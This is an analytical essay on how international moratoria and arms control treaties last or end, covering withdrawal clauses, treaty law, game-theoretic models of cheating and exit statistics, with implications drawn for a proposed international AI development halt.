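# How international moratoria and arms control treaties last or end, and what this implies for an AI halt

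## How an international restriction can end

In international moratoria and arms control treaties, states agree to stop or limit an activity that at least some of them could otherwise carry on. A moratorium is an agreed stop, with or without a treaty, that the parties present as temporary or open to review. Since the Second World War, governments have restricted commercial whaling, mining in Antarctica, nuclear testing, missile defences and several classes of weapon. Some of these restrictions have lasted for decades. Others ended when a state left or cheated, and the parties lifted a few themselves.

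The parties to an international restriction can lift it, which means ending it by a decision under its own rules. A restriction can also unravel, which means ending through withdrawals, breaches or lapse, with no joint decision to end it. Some have proposed an AI halt, an international agreement to stop developing AI beyond a stated level, for a time or indefinitely. The history of earlier restrictions bears on whether the parties could lift such a halt once they no longer needed it, and whether it would unravel before then.

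A restriction can be hard to repeal but easy to leave. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Article XV, quoted in a US Department of Justice legal memorandum (2009), gave the treaty unlimited duration but let either party withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Repeal therefore required both governments to agree, although either could leave on its own. Critics who fear that an AI halt would become permanent and critics who fear that it would collapse may both be right about the same treaty text.

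### What kind of promise it is

A treaty legally binds a state once the state has consented to it, usually by ratification. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, is a decision that members of the International Whaling Commission adopted under an existing treaty, the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946). Article V of the convention lets them change catch limits and seasons by amending an attached Schedule, so they could reverse the moratorium without ending the treaty. A single member can also escape the moratorium by leaving the treaty.

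Governments sometimes stop an activity by parallel declarations, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1958. Kartchner and Pitman, writing after the US Senate had rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, traced the growing appeal of non-binding arms control to stalled negotiations and a desire for flexibility. Under such declarations, a government can normally resume the activity at any time, without giving notice or breaking a treaty. The parties have no joint procedure for lifting the restriction, but they hardly need one.

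Scientists can declare a moratorium too. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. No state was a party to the request, so none could withdraw from it. Such a moratorium depends on reputation and on the attitudes of funders and journals, and it ends when researchers stop observing it or agree on a better arrangement.

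### Endings under the law of treaties

Negotiators can write almost any ending into a treaty. Where they leave something out, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies default rules. The convention has been in force since 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States is not one of them, but US officials have long treated many of the convention's rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

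Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), the parties can end a treaty in whatever way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all of them consent. If a treaty has a hundred parties and no termination rule of its own, all hundred must consent to end it jointly. Under Article 59, all the parties can also replace an old treaty with a new one on the same subject.

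A restriction can expire without any decision to end it. A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless the parties renew it, while a review clause only obliges them to reconsider it. Fixed terms are common. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) cites a random sample of 146 treaties in which two-thirds had a finite duration. Parties can also extend a fixed term. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 was due to end in June 2002, but its parties extended it twice, to June 2005. Expiry amounts to lifting the restriction if the parties let the date pass because they are content to stop, and to unravelling if most of them wanted to renew it but could not agree on terms.

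Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is a state's lawful departure from a treaty by giving notice. When one party leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends. A treaty among many states continues for the rest. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it continues even if membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. The Genocide Convention of 1948, for example, would lapse if withdrawals left fewer than sixteen parties. Under the default rule, a weapons ban could stay in force among a few states that never wanted the weapon, even after every state that did want it had withdrawn.

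A state that announces its withdrawal from a treaty remains bound until the notice period ends, and it stays answerable for any earlier violations. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it can cancel the withdrawal at any time before then. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) records that South Africa and the Gambia both did this after giving notice that they would leave the International Criminal Court. An announced withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence that a treaty is falling apart than a completed one.

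Under Article 60, a material breach by one party can release others. A breach is "material" if it repudiates the treaty in a way the law does not permit or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a larger one, the other parties can terminate or suspend it by unanimous agreement, either for everyone or only between themselves and the violator. Without unanimity, a party can only suspend. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and any party other than the violator may suspend its own performance if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

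That last rule matters most for arms control, since a state that secretly builds a forbidden weapon threatens every party that has complied. Suspension is legally temporary, and Article 72 obliges the parties to refrain from acts that would obstruct the treaty's return. But if a state builds the weapon during the suspension, it may not be able to undo that.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state that had signed a restriction on a fast-moving technology could not easily argue that it had not foreseen progress in that technology. A state also cannot rely on a change that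 its own breach caused. A state that invokes changed circumstances or another party's breach must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

A state can also openly violate a restriction while remaining a party to it. The restriction then stays legally in force, and the state is in breach. Whether the restriction holds in practice depends on how the other parties respond.

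It is hardest to say when a restriction ended if it remains on paper while exceptions grow. The Vienna Convention's list of endings is meant to be complete, but Helfer notes that in practice treaties also fall into disuse. Exceptions can have a similar effect without anyone breaking the rules. For instance, Article VIII of the Whaling Convention lets any member government license its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research, and the government itself sets the numbers and conditions.

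### Six kinds of exit clause

Most governments that leave a treaty can use its exit clause, so they don't need to argue about breach or changed circumstances. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer reviewed the handbooks that treaty drafters use and found that exit clauses fall mostly into six types. Several of the examples here come from the United Nations handbook of 2003.

1. Exit at any time. A state may leave the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) by written notice, which takes effect a year later.
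2. No exit for a fixed number of years. A party to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (2001) must wait three years after the convention enters into force for it, and then give a year's notice.
3. Exit only at fixed intervals. Conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO) typically open a one-year window every ten years. According to the ILO's *Content of final provisions*, its conference adopted the window system in 1928 because a right to leave at any time had made the members' mutual obligations precarious.
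4. Exit on one occasion only, which may be a date or an event. Under Article XII of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in the University of Oslo's text, a right to give notice arises if a review conference approves an amendment that then fails to enter into force within two years.
5. Automatic exit on joining a later agreement. A state that ratifies the ILO's Minimum Age Convention of 1973 and accepts a minimum age of at least 15 for work in maritime fishing thereby leaves the 1959 convention on the age of fishermen.
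6. Silence. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) has no exit clause.

If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention applies. A state may then leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, replied that withdrawal did not appear possible unless every other party agreed. Three years later, North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant, apparently accepting that it was still bound.

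The law is less settled on whether a country may leave an arms control agreement that doesn't mention withdrawal. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared an early draft of the rule for the UN's International Law Commission, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely if they had no exit clause. The list divided the commission, and the final text omitted it. Still, negotiators who wanted to make lawful withdrawal as difficult as possible would probably do best not to mention it in the treaty. An express ban on leaving would be close to unprecedented. Helfer wrote in 2019 that he knew of no international instrument containing one.

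A determined government can leave a treaty even if the treaty has no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no such clause, and the Soviet Union and several allies had earlier left the World Health Organization, whose constitution also lacks one. Helfer points out that these states returned within a few years and went along with the pretense that they had only stopped participating for a while.

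### The supreme-interests clause

Arms control has its own exit clause, which most resembles the fourth type. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water contains an early version. The treaty is of unlimited duration, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, according to the text in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has the same condition and notice period, but a state leaving it must also notify the UN Security Council and specify the events. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* describes a version with six months' notice in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 and notes that numerous other arms control agreements have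 similar terms.

Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues that the words "if it decides" let the departing state judge every part of the clause's seemingly demanding test, subject only to a duty of good faith. On this reading, other governments and the Security Council may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it, and a defective notice does not cancel the withdrawal.

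Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), by contrast, call the right to withdraw from the NPT a qualified one. The law journal note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the jurist Egon Schwelb, who similarly argued that the parties cannot have meant to give each state an unfettered right to free itself. Yet Schwelb agreed with Joyner that states interpret the clause for themselves, and Joyner accepts that they have a duty of good faith. The disagreement affects what other governments may say about a withdrawal, but it seems to have much less effect on whether the withdrawal happens.

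Early practice supports this. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström examined the first two uses of the withdrawal clause, by the United States to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002 and by North Korea to leave the NPT in 2003. He found neither state's reasons persuasive, saw no sign that the duty to explain had moderated either decision, and concluded that neither state had suffered for leaving. He wrote this soon after the withdrawals, before the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 following its first nuclear test.

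The notice periods are also short. A restriction on nuclear weapons can end with three months' notice, which is very little warning. Treaties in general most often require twelve or six months, according to Helfer.

Even without an exit clause, a state might have other arguments for leaving a treaty. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) cite the view that exit clauses in disarmament treaties do not displace the Vienna Convention's rules on breach and changed circumstances. They also suggest that suspending a treaty could be another way to press other parties to disarm.

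### Votes, and what happens without one

Whether a restriction is lifted depends heavily on how many parties must agree and on what happens if they do not. The Whaling Commission takes ordinary decisions by a simple majority of members voting, but needs three-quarters to amend the Schedule. If forty governments vote on a proposal to lift a ban, twenty-one can lift it under a simple majority rule. Under a three-quarters rule, lifting it takes thirty votes, so eleven opponents can keep the ban in place, and under a consensus rule a single opponent can.

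Those numbers assume that the ban continues by default. If it instead has a sunset clause, and the same voting rule applies to renewal, the eleven governments that could have kept the ban in force can end it by refusing to extend it. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 2000, the council needed the same two-thirds majority of the votes to extend the agreement past September 2007 or to terminate it early. If the members had deadlocked, the agreement would have expired as scheduled.

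Silence can also count as agreement. When the CTBT's Executive Council makes a recommendation on certain technical changes to the treaty's accompanying rules, the recommendation passes if no party objects within 90 days. A restriction could in principle end the same way. A finding that the danger has passed would take effect unless even one party objected, in which case the matter would go to a vote.

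Some treaties let a member opt out of a decision without leaving the treaty. Under the Whaling Convention's objection procedure, a government has 90 days to object to an amendment. If any government does, the amendment is delayed another 90 days so that others can object too, and then binds only the members that have not objected. This makes restrictions easier to adopt, because opponents have less reason to fight them. But a ban can also pass with a large majority and not bind the few states that engage in the activity.

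Voting rules that make a restriction hard to lift may also encourage unravelling, because a government that wants the restriction to end but cannot find three-quarters of the votes can usually still leave by itself. Under Article XI of the Whaling Convention, when one member gives notice of withdrawal, any other member can leave on the same day if it gives its own notice within a month of receiving a copy of the first.

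### When a restriction has worked

The easiest thing to measure about a restriction is whether it is still in force, but that is a poor test of whether it worked. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which is still in force, forbids states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where neither superpower had shown much interest in putting them. We can therefore learn little from its survival about whether a ban could restrain a government that badly wanted what the ban forbids.

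Better evidence comes from comparing what states did with what they would have done without the agreement. Nobody can observe the alternative directly, but there are signs of it in budgets and plans that predate the agreement, the behaviour of capable states that never joined, and what states do after leaving. The ABM Treaty is more informative here than the Seabed Treaty, even though it ended. According to Ahlström, the United States left because the missile defences it planned to develop would have violated the treaty. For at least part of its thirty years, then, the treaty evidently kept a powerful state from doing something it wanted to do.

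A restriction meant to be temporary should also be judged by whether the parties ended it once the reason for it had gone. If it outlasts its reason, it has failed at being temporary, even though it did not unravel. Judging this requires a record of the reason, preferably from before anyone had an interest in describing it differently. A review clause with a stated condition provides that record. If a treaty has unlimited duration and no stated condition for ending, later governments may argue about what has to change before it can end.

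## Theories of why states stay in agreements or leave them

Governments can leave most arms control treaties within months, yet many stay for decades. Most theories start from what a government gains by staying. No authority above states can force them to keep a promise, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by complying than by cheating or leaving, given how the others would respond.

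### Cheating in a repeated game

Two rival states that agree not to build a weapon can face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each would most like to be the only one with the weapon, but both would rather go without it than pay for an arms race. If they faced this choice only once, each would do better to build the weapon, whatever the other did. If they face it repeatedly, a cheater also has to consider retaliation.

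Let *c* be what a state gets in each period while both states comply. A state that cheats gets a larger payoff, *d*, in each of the *k* periods before the other side detects it. The other side then starts building too, and the cheater gets *p* per period from then on. The discount factor δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures patience. A payoff one period from now is worth δ times the same payoff today.

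Complying forever is worth c/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth d(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) up to the moment of detection, plus pδᵏ/(1 − δ) afterwards. As long as d is larger than p, the state does at least as well by complying if

δᵏ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

On the right, d − c is what the cheater gains per period before detection, and d − p is how much its payoff drops once the other side responds. The left side shrinks as detection takes longer, because the cheater gives less weight to a later punishment.

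If c = 3, d = 5, p = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, the agreement survives a detection lag of up to six periods. In total, complying is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a lag of six periods and 30.9 with seven. If d rises to 20, the right side becomes about 0.895 and the agreement survives a lag of at most one period, because with a lag of two, cheating would be worth 46.1, compared with 30 for complying.

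A state that doubts an agreement will last gives less weight to its future benefits, just as an impatient state does. Suppose again that d = 5, but that each period the agreement has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing for some unrelated reason, leaving both states with 1 per period. The effective discount factor falls to 0.81, and the agreement now survives a lag of at most three periods instead of six. Governments that expect an agreement to collapse therefore have more reason to cheat on it, which makes collapse more likely.

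A state that withdraws openly gives up the advantage of secrecy. If the other side responds at once, k is zero, and the state stays as long as c is at least as large as p. So in this model slow detection leads to cheating, while a state withdraws openly only if it would rather have no agreement. A new threat from a third country or a change of government could lead it to prefer that.

### Breakout time

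If p is larger than c, the cheater ends up permanently better off than under the agreement, and the condition fails at any detection lag. With c = 3, d = 5 and p = 4, for example, the right side is 2, and δᵏ can never exceed 1. Even a cheater caught immediately would get 4 per period instead of 3, so faster detection would not save the agreement.

This could happen if the cheater gained something that the others could neither take away nor match. Much then depends on breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons a restriction needs to gain the forbidden capability. If a warship takes three years to build and rivals notice after one year, they have two years to build their own or apply pressure. If a weapon takes three months to build and rivals notice after six, the weapon already exists before they can respond.

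An agreement can survive even if the breakout time is short. If the others can catch up a year later, the cheater gets a one-year advantage and then faces an arms race, so p may still be low. A short breakout time is dangerous when the lead also lasts, which some people expect of advanced AI.

Breakout time also affects how much warning an honest withdrawal gives. A state that complies until its notice period ends can only start building then, so the other states get the notice period plus the breakout time. If the weapon takes five years to build, for example, three months' notice gives them five years and three months of warning.

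### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can shorten the detection lag, but inspectors may also learn things unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled a state that might arm and a rival that might monitor it. A deal needs enough transparency for the rival to catch cheating in time. However, if inspections reveal too much, the rival may do better by using the information to attack or out-arm the inspected state. Sometimes any inspections thorough enough to catch cheating in time would also reveal too much, so the two sides make no deal.

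The severity of this trade-off depends on what the parties restrict and how low they set the limit. Plants that produce fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, are large, slow and few. Turning the material into bombs is a smaller activity that could take place at many military bases. A ban on producing the material is therefore easier to verify without exposing other secrets than a ban on building bombs. Holding a skilled nuclear state to a hundred weapons also takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power less.

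Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods of arms competition. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

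Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the most striking case. To confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but obstructed these inspections, and US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

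The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. US negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but their own government decided it could not accept them, and the two sides settled for narrower ones. US officials also devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile at a missile factory without revealing the design of a permitted one.

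The theory fits these cases well, though the evidence for how severe the trade-off was comes largely from the same negotiations whose outcome the theory is meant to explain. Coe and Vaynman were also explaining why states make so few arms control deals, not how long the deals last, but their argument can be applied to how deals end. A treaty that relies on satellites could fail if the weapon became small enough to hide, or if relations grew so hostile that a party no longer dared to admit inspectors.

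Their result on breakout is more hopeful than the simple condition above. If inspections exposed no other secrets, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, no matter how quickly one side could arm or how slowly the other could respond. The result differs because the states in their model can bargain. If p is larger than c on the present terms, the rival can offer concessions that raise c, and both sides save the cost of arming.

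### When retaliation hurts the retaliators

The repeated-game model assumes that the other parties will retaliate against a defector. This is plausible with two rivals, since a state whose enemy is arming usually wants to arm as well. It is less plausible for a shared good such as a stable climate, because countries that punish a defector by ending their own cooperation also harm themselves and each other.

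Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, explains why countries may leave an agreement even when all of them would be better off if everyone stayed. Suppose there are five countries, and each one that cooperates gives up 4 units and provides 3 to every country, including itself. If all five cooperate, each ends up with 11. If one leaves, it gets 12. The other four could threaten to stop cooperating in response, but the threat isn't credible because they would get 8 each by continuing and nothing by stopping. More countries leave until only two cooperate. Neither of these gains by leaving, because the other would lose by cooperating alone and would stop too. The two cooperators get 2 each and the other three countries get 6 each, for a total of 22, compared with 55 if all five cooperated.

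Now let the cost be 149 and the benefit 1. With 150 countries, all can cooperate, because if one left, the rest would gain nothing by continuing. But each country is only 1 better off than if nobody had cooperated. In Barrett's model, large groups can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly gloomy conclusion with two earlier models.

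Barrett also analysed a case in which every signatory complies, and the results were much the same, because a state could still decline to sign. His main practical example is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol restricts trade with countries outside it, which gives them a reason to join. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases has no comparable deterrent. Barrett adds that the industrial countries would have wanted to ban the ozone-depleting chemicals anyway, so the Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem.

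Barrett's model assumes that all countries are identical and that none can be excluded from the benefits of an agreement. Weapons bans often differ because a few states may hold nearly all of the relevant capability. In those cases, the number of signatories matters less than whether those few states have joined and can credibly threaten each other.

### Uncertainty about the future

In these models the parties know the payoffs, but real governments have to guess, and many treaties allow for wrong guesses. Some have an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation while remaining a party. Others expire, so that the parties can renegotiate with better information.

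Koremenos studied these choices in a random sample of 234 agreements. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) reports that the typical agreement has a limited duration and a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. More than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. Her earlier paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), reports that states use limited durations more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when such terms are more burdensome. A reply, *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements*, argues that the choice also depends heavily on the legal arrangements already in place when states negotiate.

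A long treaty is not necessarily a serious one. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) uses the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided the export market into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent division would probably have been impossible to negotiate, but all sides could accept a temporary one. Later agreements revised the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. The United States supported the scheme to stabilise Latin American economies during the Cold War, and no longer had that reason once the Cold War ended. Koremenos compares ending an agreement that is no longer needed to discharging a patient from hospital after a broken limb has healed.

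In a repeated game, a fixed end date can weaken cooperation. If everyone knows which period is last, nobody can punish cheating that stays hidden until then. Each side then expects the other to cheat near the end and has less reason to comply earlier. In the textbook version, cooperation fails from the first period. The coffee agreements avoided this, presumably because their members expected to bargain with each other again. A limited duration is therefore safest where the parties expect to renew or replace the agreement, or where the forbidden activity will no longer be dangerous when the restriction ends.

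### Easy exit or strict exit

Helfer argues that an easy exit should attract more states to a treaty and allow negotiators to agree on deeper commitments, because a government that regrets joining can leave with little penalty. After the treaty enters into force, however, the same right encourages governments to leave, or threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Even a government that intends to stay has less reason to spend money on complying, for instance by closing factories it might need again, if it fears its partners will soon leave.

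Strict exit rules will lead some states to refuse to join, and those that do join may violate the treaty if complying becomes much more burdensome than they expected. Negotiators cannot simply add penalties for leaving, because few treaties outside trade can include a credible threat of fines or other sanctions. Most rely instead on a state's fear for its reputation, the loss of membership benefits, and pressure applied outside the treaty.

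Governments seem to weigh these risks differently depending on the partner. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit terms of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties. Treaties between a capital-exporting democracy and a capital-importing country bound both sides for longer when the importing country was less democratic. The exporters apparently gave up some of their own freedom to leave in order to bind partners they trusted less.

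A slow exit process can also outlast a government's policy of leaving. President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in June 2017, but under the agreement's terms it took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. The United States was out for just 107 days (Huikuri and Shim).

In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) examined whether an easy exit attracts more members. They studied 619 environmental agreements, mainly using signatures from 2004 to 2014. Agreements that required more than twelve months' notice of withdrawal had roughly eight to ten times the odds of gaining a further signature, depending on the model, compared with those that required twelve months. Agreements that required less notice, or specified no notice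 period, had lower odds than the twelve-month group.

These results only partly support Helfer's argument. Agreements with a standard withdrawal clause attracted more signatures than agreements without a notice period, but shorter notice periods did not increase signatures. States may have valued knowing that their partners could not leave suddenly. The finding on long notice is fragile, however, because only about 2% of the agreements, or roughly a dozen, required more than twelve months' notice, and the effect was negative in data from 1994 to 2004. States were also more likely to sign an agreement if they had already signed others with the same notice period, so habit may explain part of the pattern. The results do not show whether exit clauses produced deeper commitments.

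### How restrictions lock in

A restriction can itself reduce what states gain by leaving. Once a state has closed its factories and its engineers have retired or found other work, starting again takes longer and costs more. If lost skills cut the cheating payoff in the first example from 5 to 4, the agreement would survive a detection lag of ten periods instead of six. The effect is weaker if the skills survive. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq kept the people it needed to restart its weapons programmes after the programmes were gone. Skills also survive if a civilian industry uses them.

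A treaty may also change politics at home. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes supporters of disarmament who expect treaties to weaken the organisations that build and promote weapons, and to create new coalitions that want the money spent elsewhere. Critics reply that these organisations arise from conflicts between states, so they would grow back if a conflict revived. Other supporters value a treaty because it limits an adversary more than it limits their own country, and they have little reason to defend it once that advantage is gone.

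A long ban can also stigmatize an activity, so that a government damages its reputation by resuming it, even after a lawful withdrawal. Where a ban continues by default, governments that have lost interest in it help to preserve it by doing nothing.

All of this protects a restriction from unravelling, but it can also stop the parties from lifting one they no longer need. Once a banned industry has disappeared, no companies are left to lobby for its return, but the officials and campaigners who work on the ban can still defend it. Such lock-in is hard to prove because some bans, like the Seabed Treaty, may last simply because states have little desire to do what they prohibit.

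### Predictions for the cases

If the repeated-game account is right, restrictions on slow and visible activities should rarely end through secret cheating. Limits on battleships and missile defences, for example, should end through open withdrawal, after a government decides it is better off without them. Secret violations and disputes about them should be more common where the weapon is easy to hide, as with the mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty. Bans on nuclear testing should hold best for the kinds of test that other countries can detect.

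Whaling is a good test of Barrett's theory. Most members of the International Whaling Commission do not hunt whales and could hardly punish a whaling state by starting. If the theory is right, countries that want to hunt will opt out or leave, and the rest will carry on without them, unless the non-whaling members use some other penalty, such as trade sanctions.

Koremenos's work implies that agreements with an end date should cope better with changing conditions than permanent ones. The INF Treaty had unlimited duration, while New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a fixed term, so we can roughly compare the two. Helfer's account implies that the short notice periods for withdrawal in arms control treaties should have made states more willing to join, but also let them leave quickly under pressure.

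If lock-in is strong, withdrawals should become rarer as a restriction ages, and states that leave should be slow to resume the activity. Landmines are a hard case for lock-in because they are cheap to make, and a frightened government can soon replace the ones it destroyed. Antarctica never had a mining industry, so if the mining ban there has locked in, lost expertise cannot be the reason. The restrictions that governments lifted on purpose are the most important evidence. If lock-in usually holds, there should be very few of them, and most should have had an end date or a review from the start.

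## What the statistics on treaty withdrawal show

Helfer found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* used the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties, and found 1,430 withdrawals and 74,255 ratifications across 2,579 treaties between 1945 and 2010. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counted more than 4,800 withdrawals in UN records for 1919 to 2019.

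Bang-Jensen's total is the largest partly because it covers a century. Schmidt's data contained 3,116 withdrawals before he narrowed them by date and type, so the choice of period and definitions can double a count. Schmidt also counted more than twice as many ratifications as Helfer, probably because he included accessions, successions and other ways a state can become bound by a treaty.

Schmidt then identified 572 of the 1,430 withdrawals as cases in which one state left while other parties remained bound. In most of the others, states had acted together to end an outdated treaty, had replaced it, or had transferred their obligations to another body, as Greece did when it joined the European Economic Community in 1981. A state that ratifies the ILO's Minimum Age Convention automatically leaves nine other agreements, so a single decision to adopt newer rules can look like nine withdrawals.

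| Count | Period | Exits | Ratifications | Exits per 100 ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer, all withdrawals | 1945–2004 | 1,547 | 32,021 | 4.8 |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 1945–2010 | 1,430 | 74,255 | 1.9 |
| Schmidt, unilateral exits | 1945–2010 | 572 | 74,255 | 0.8 |

None of these ratios is a yearly risk, and recent ratifications have had less time to end in withdrawal. The choice between them still matters a lot. Suppose a restriction fails if any one of ten states leaves. If each state had an independent 0.8% chance of leaving, the restriction would have about an 8% chance of failing. If each had a 4.8% chance, the chance of failure would be about 39%. Schmidt's narrower count is the better guide to unravelling, since a joint decision to end a treaty is more like lifting a restriction.

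Withdrawals are also concentrated in a few treaties. By the end of Helfer's period, only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost a member. He infers that a few treaties turned out badly for many of their members. Among the 265 treaties from 1945 to 1949, 14% had lost a member. These treaties had also had the most time to lose one, so the higher share doesn't necessarily count against lock-in, which should make withdrawals rarer as a treaty ages.

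Some withdrawals are signs of progress. Bang-Jensen found that Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan were among the states most prone to leaving treaties, even relative to the number they had joined. States with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely than others to leave early ILO conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting them. A government may leave a treaty because its restrictions no longer serve their purpose and the other parties have not yet ended it.

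### What the counts miss

Helfer and Schmidt both excluded treaties between two states. Helfer did so partly because the records are less complete, and he notes that withdrawals from them are much more numerous. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is therefore missing from both counts, although it is one of the most relevant cases for arms control.

Many of the treaties that remain in the data require little. As Schmidt points out, some only write down what their members already do. We learn little when such treaties survive, as the Seabed Treaty has. Low exit rates also partly reflect who joined, because a government that expects to want a weapon will often stay out of a treaty banning it.

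These data don't capture cheating, which is their most serious gap. A state that secretly builds a forbidden weapon while remaining in the treaty counts the same as one that complies. The data also seem to miss some open departures that break the treaty's rules. Schmidt identified 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally, and only two of those departures violated the treaty's own terms. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave none instead of six months when it left the International Rice Commission. Schmidt suspects that lawful exits are more likely to reach the register than unlawful ones.

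### How little there is on arms control

Bang-Jensen found that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour and environmental ones. Schmidt's data show a similar pattern, with only nine first exits from 244 security treaties, or 3.7 per hundred treaties. The figures are 8.6 for environmental treaties, 11.5 for economic treaties and 19.4 for human rights treaties. These comparisons are rough because some treaties fall into several categories and the ratios don't adjust for a treaty's age or size.

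With only nine events, the true rate could easily be half or double the observed one. Many security treaties are also not about weapons, and the data end in 2010, before the United States left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over each other's territory to observe military forces. The rate may be low because governments are reluctant to abandon security commitments, because they join only undemanding ones, or because they prefer cheating to leaving.

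There is even less research on which arms control agreements last. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis (Budlong 2021), compared agreements by their design. The long-lived ones had at least one nuclear-armed member and did not promise to transfer technology. Only a few agreements made such a promise, so the evidence for the technology finding is limited.

More surprisingly, Budlong also associated a lack of verification with longer-lasting treaties, and suggested that there may be an ideal level of verification. I am wary of concluding from this that inspections shorten treaties.

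Treaties that require little of their members need little verification, and they tend to last because nobody has a reason to leave. Budlong measured how long agreements lasted but not whether states complied with them. The thesis also cites the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who found that an arms control agreement is more likely to be binding if it builds on an earlier one.

### Whether one exit brings others

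Of the 572 unilateral exits in Schmidt's data, 350 (61%) came after another state had already left the same treaty, and Schmidt describes exits as contagious. But a later exit may have the same cause as the first, or come decades afterwards for unrelated reasons.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, are more sceptical about contagion. Using news reports and archives, they found 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. They counted an organisation as formal if it had a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Most withdrawals involved one state with a particular complaint about one organisation. The two views are compatible, since an earlier exit could multiply a very small risk of withdrawal several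 times and still leave it small.

Other states are more likely to follow when a powerful state leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, eight more countries, including France, Belgium and Denmark, left by 2017. Britain's departure may have made membership less valuable to the others, or all nine may have been dissatisfied for the same reasons. The order of the departures is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

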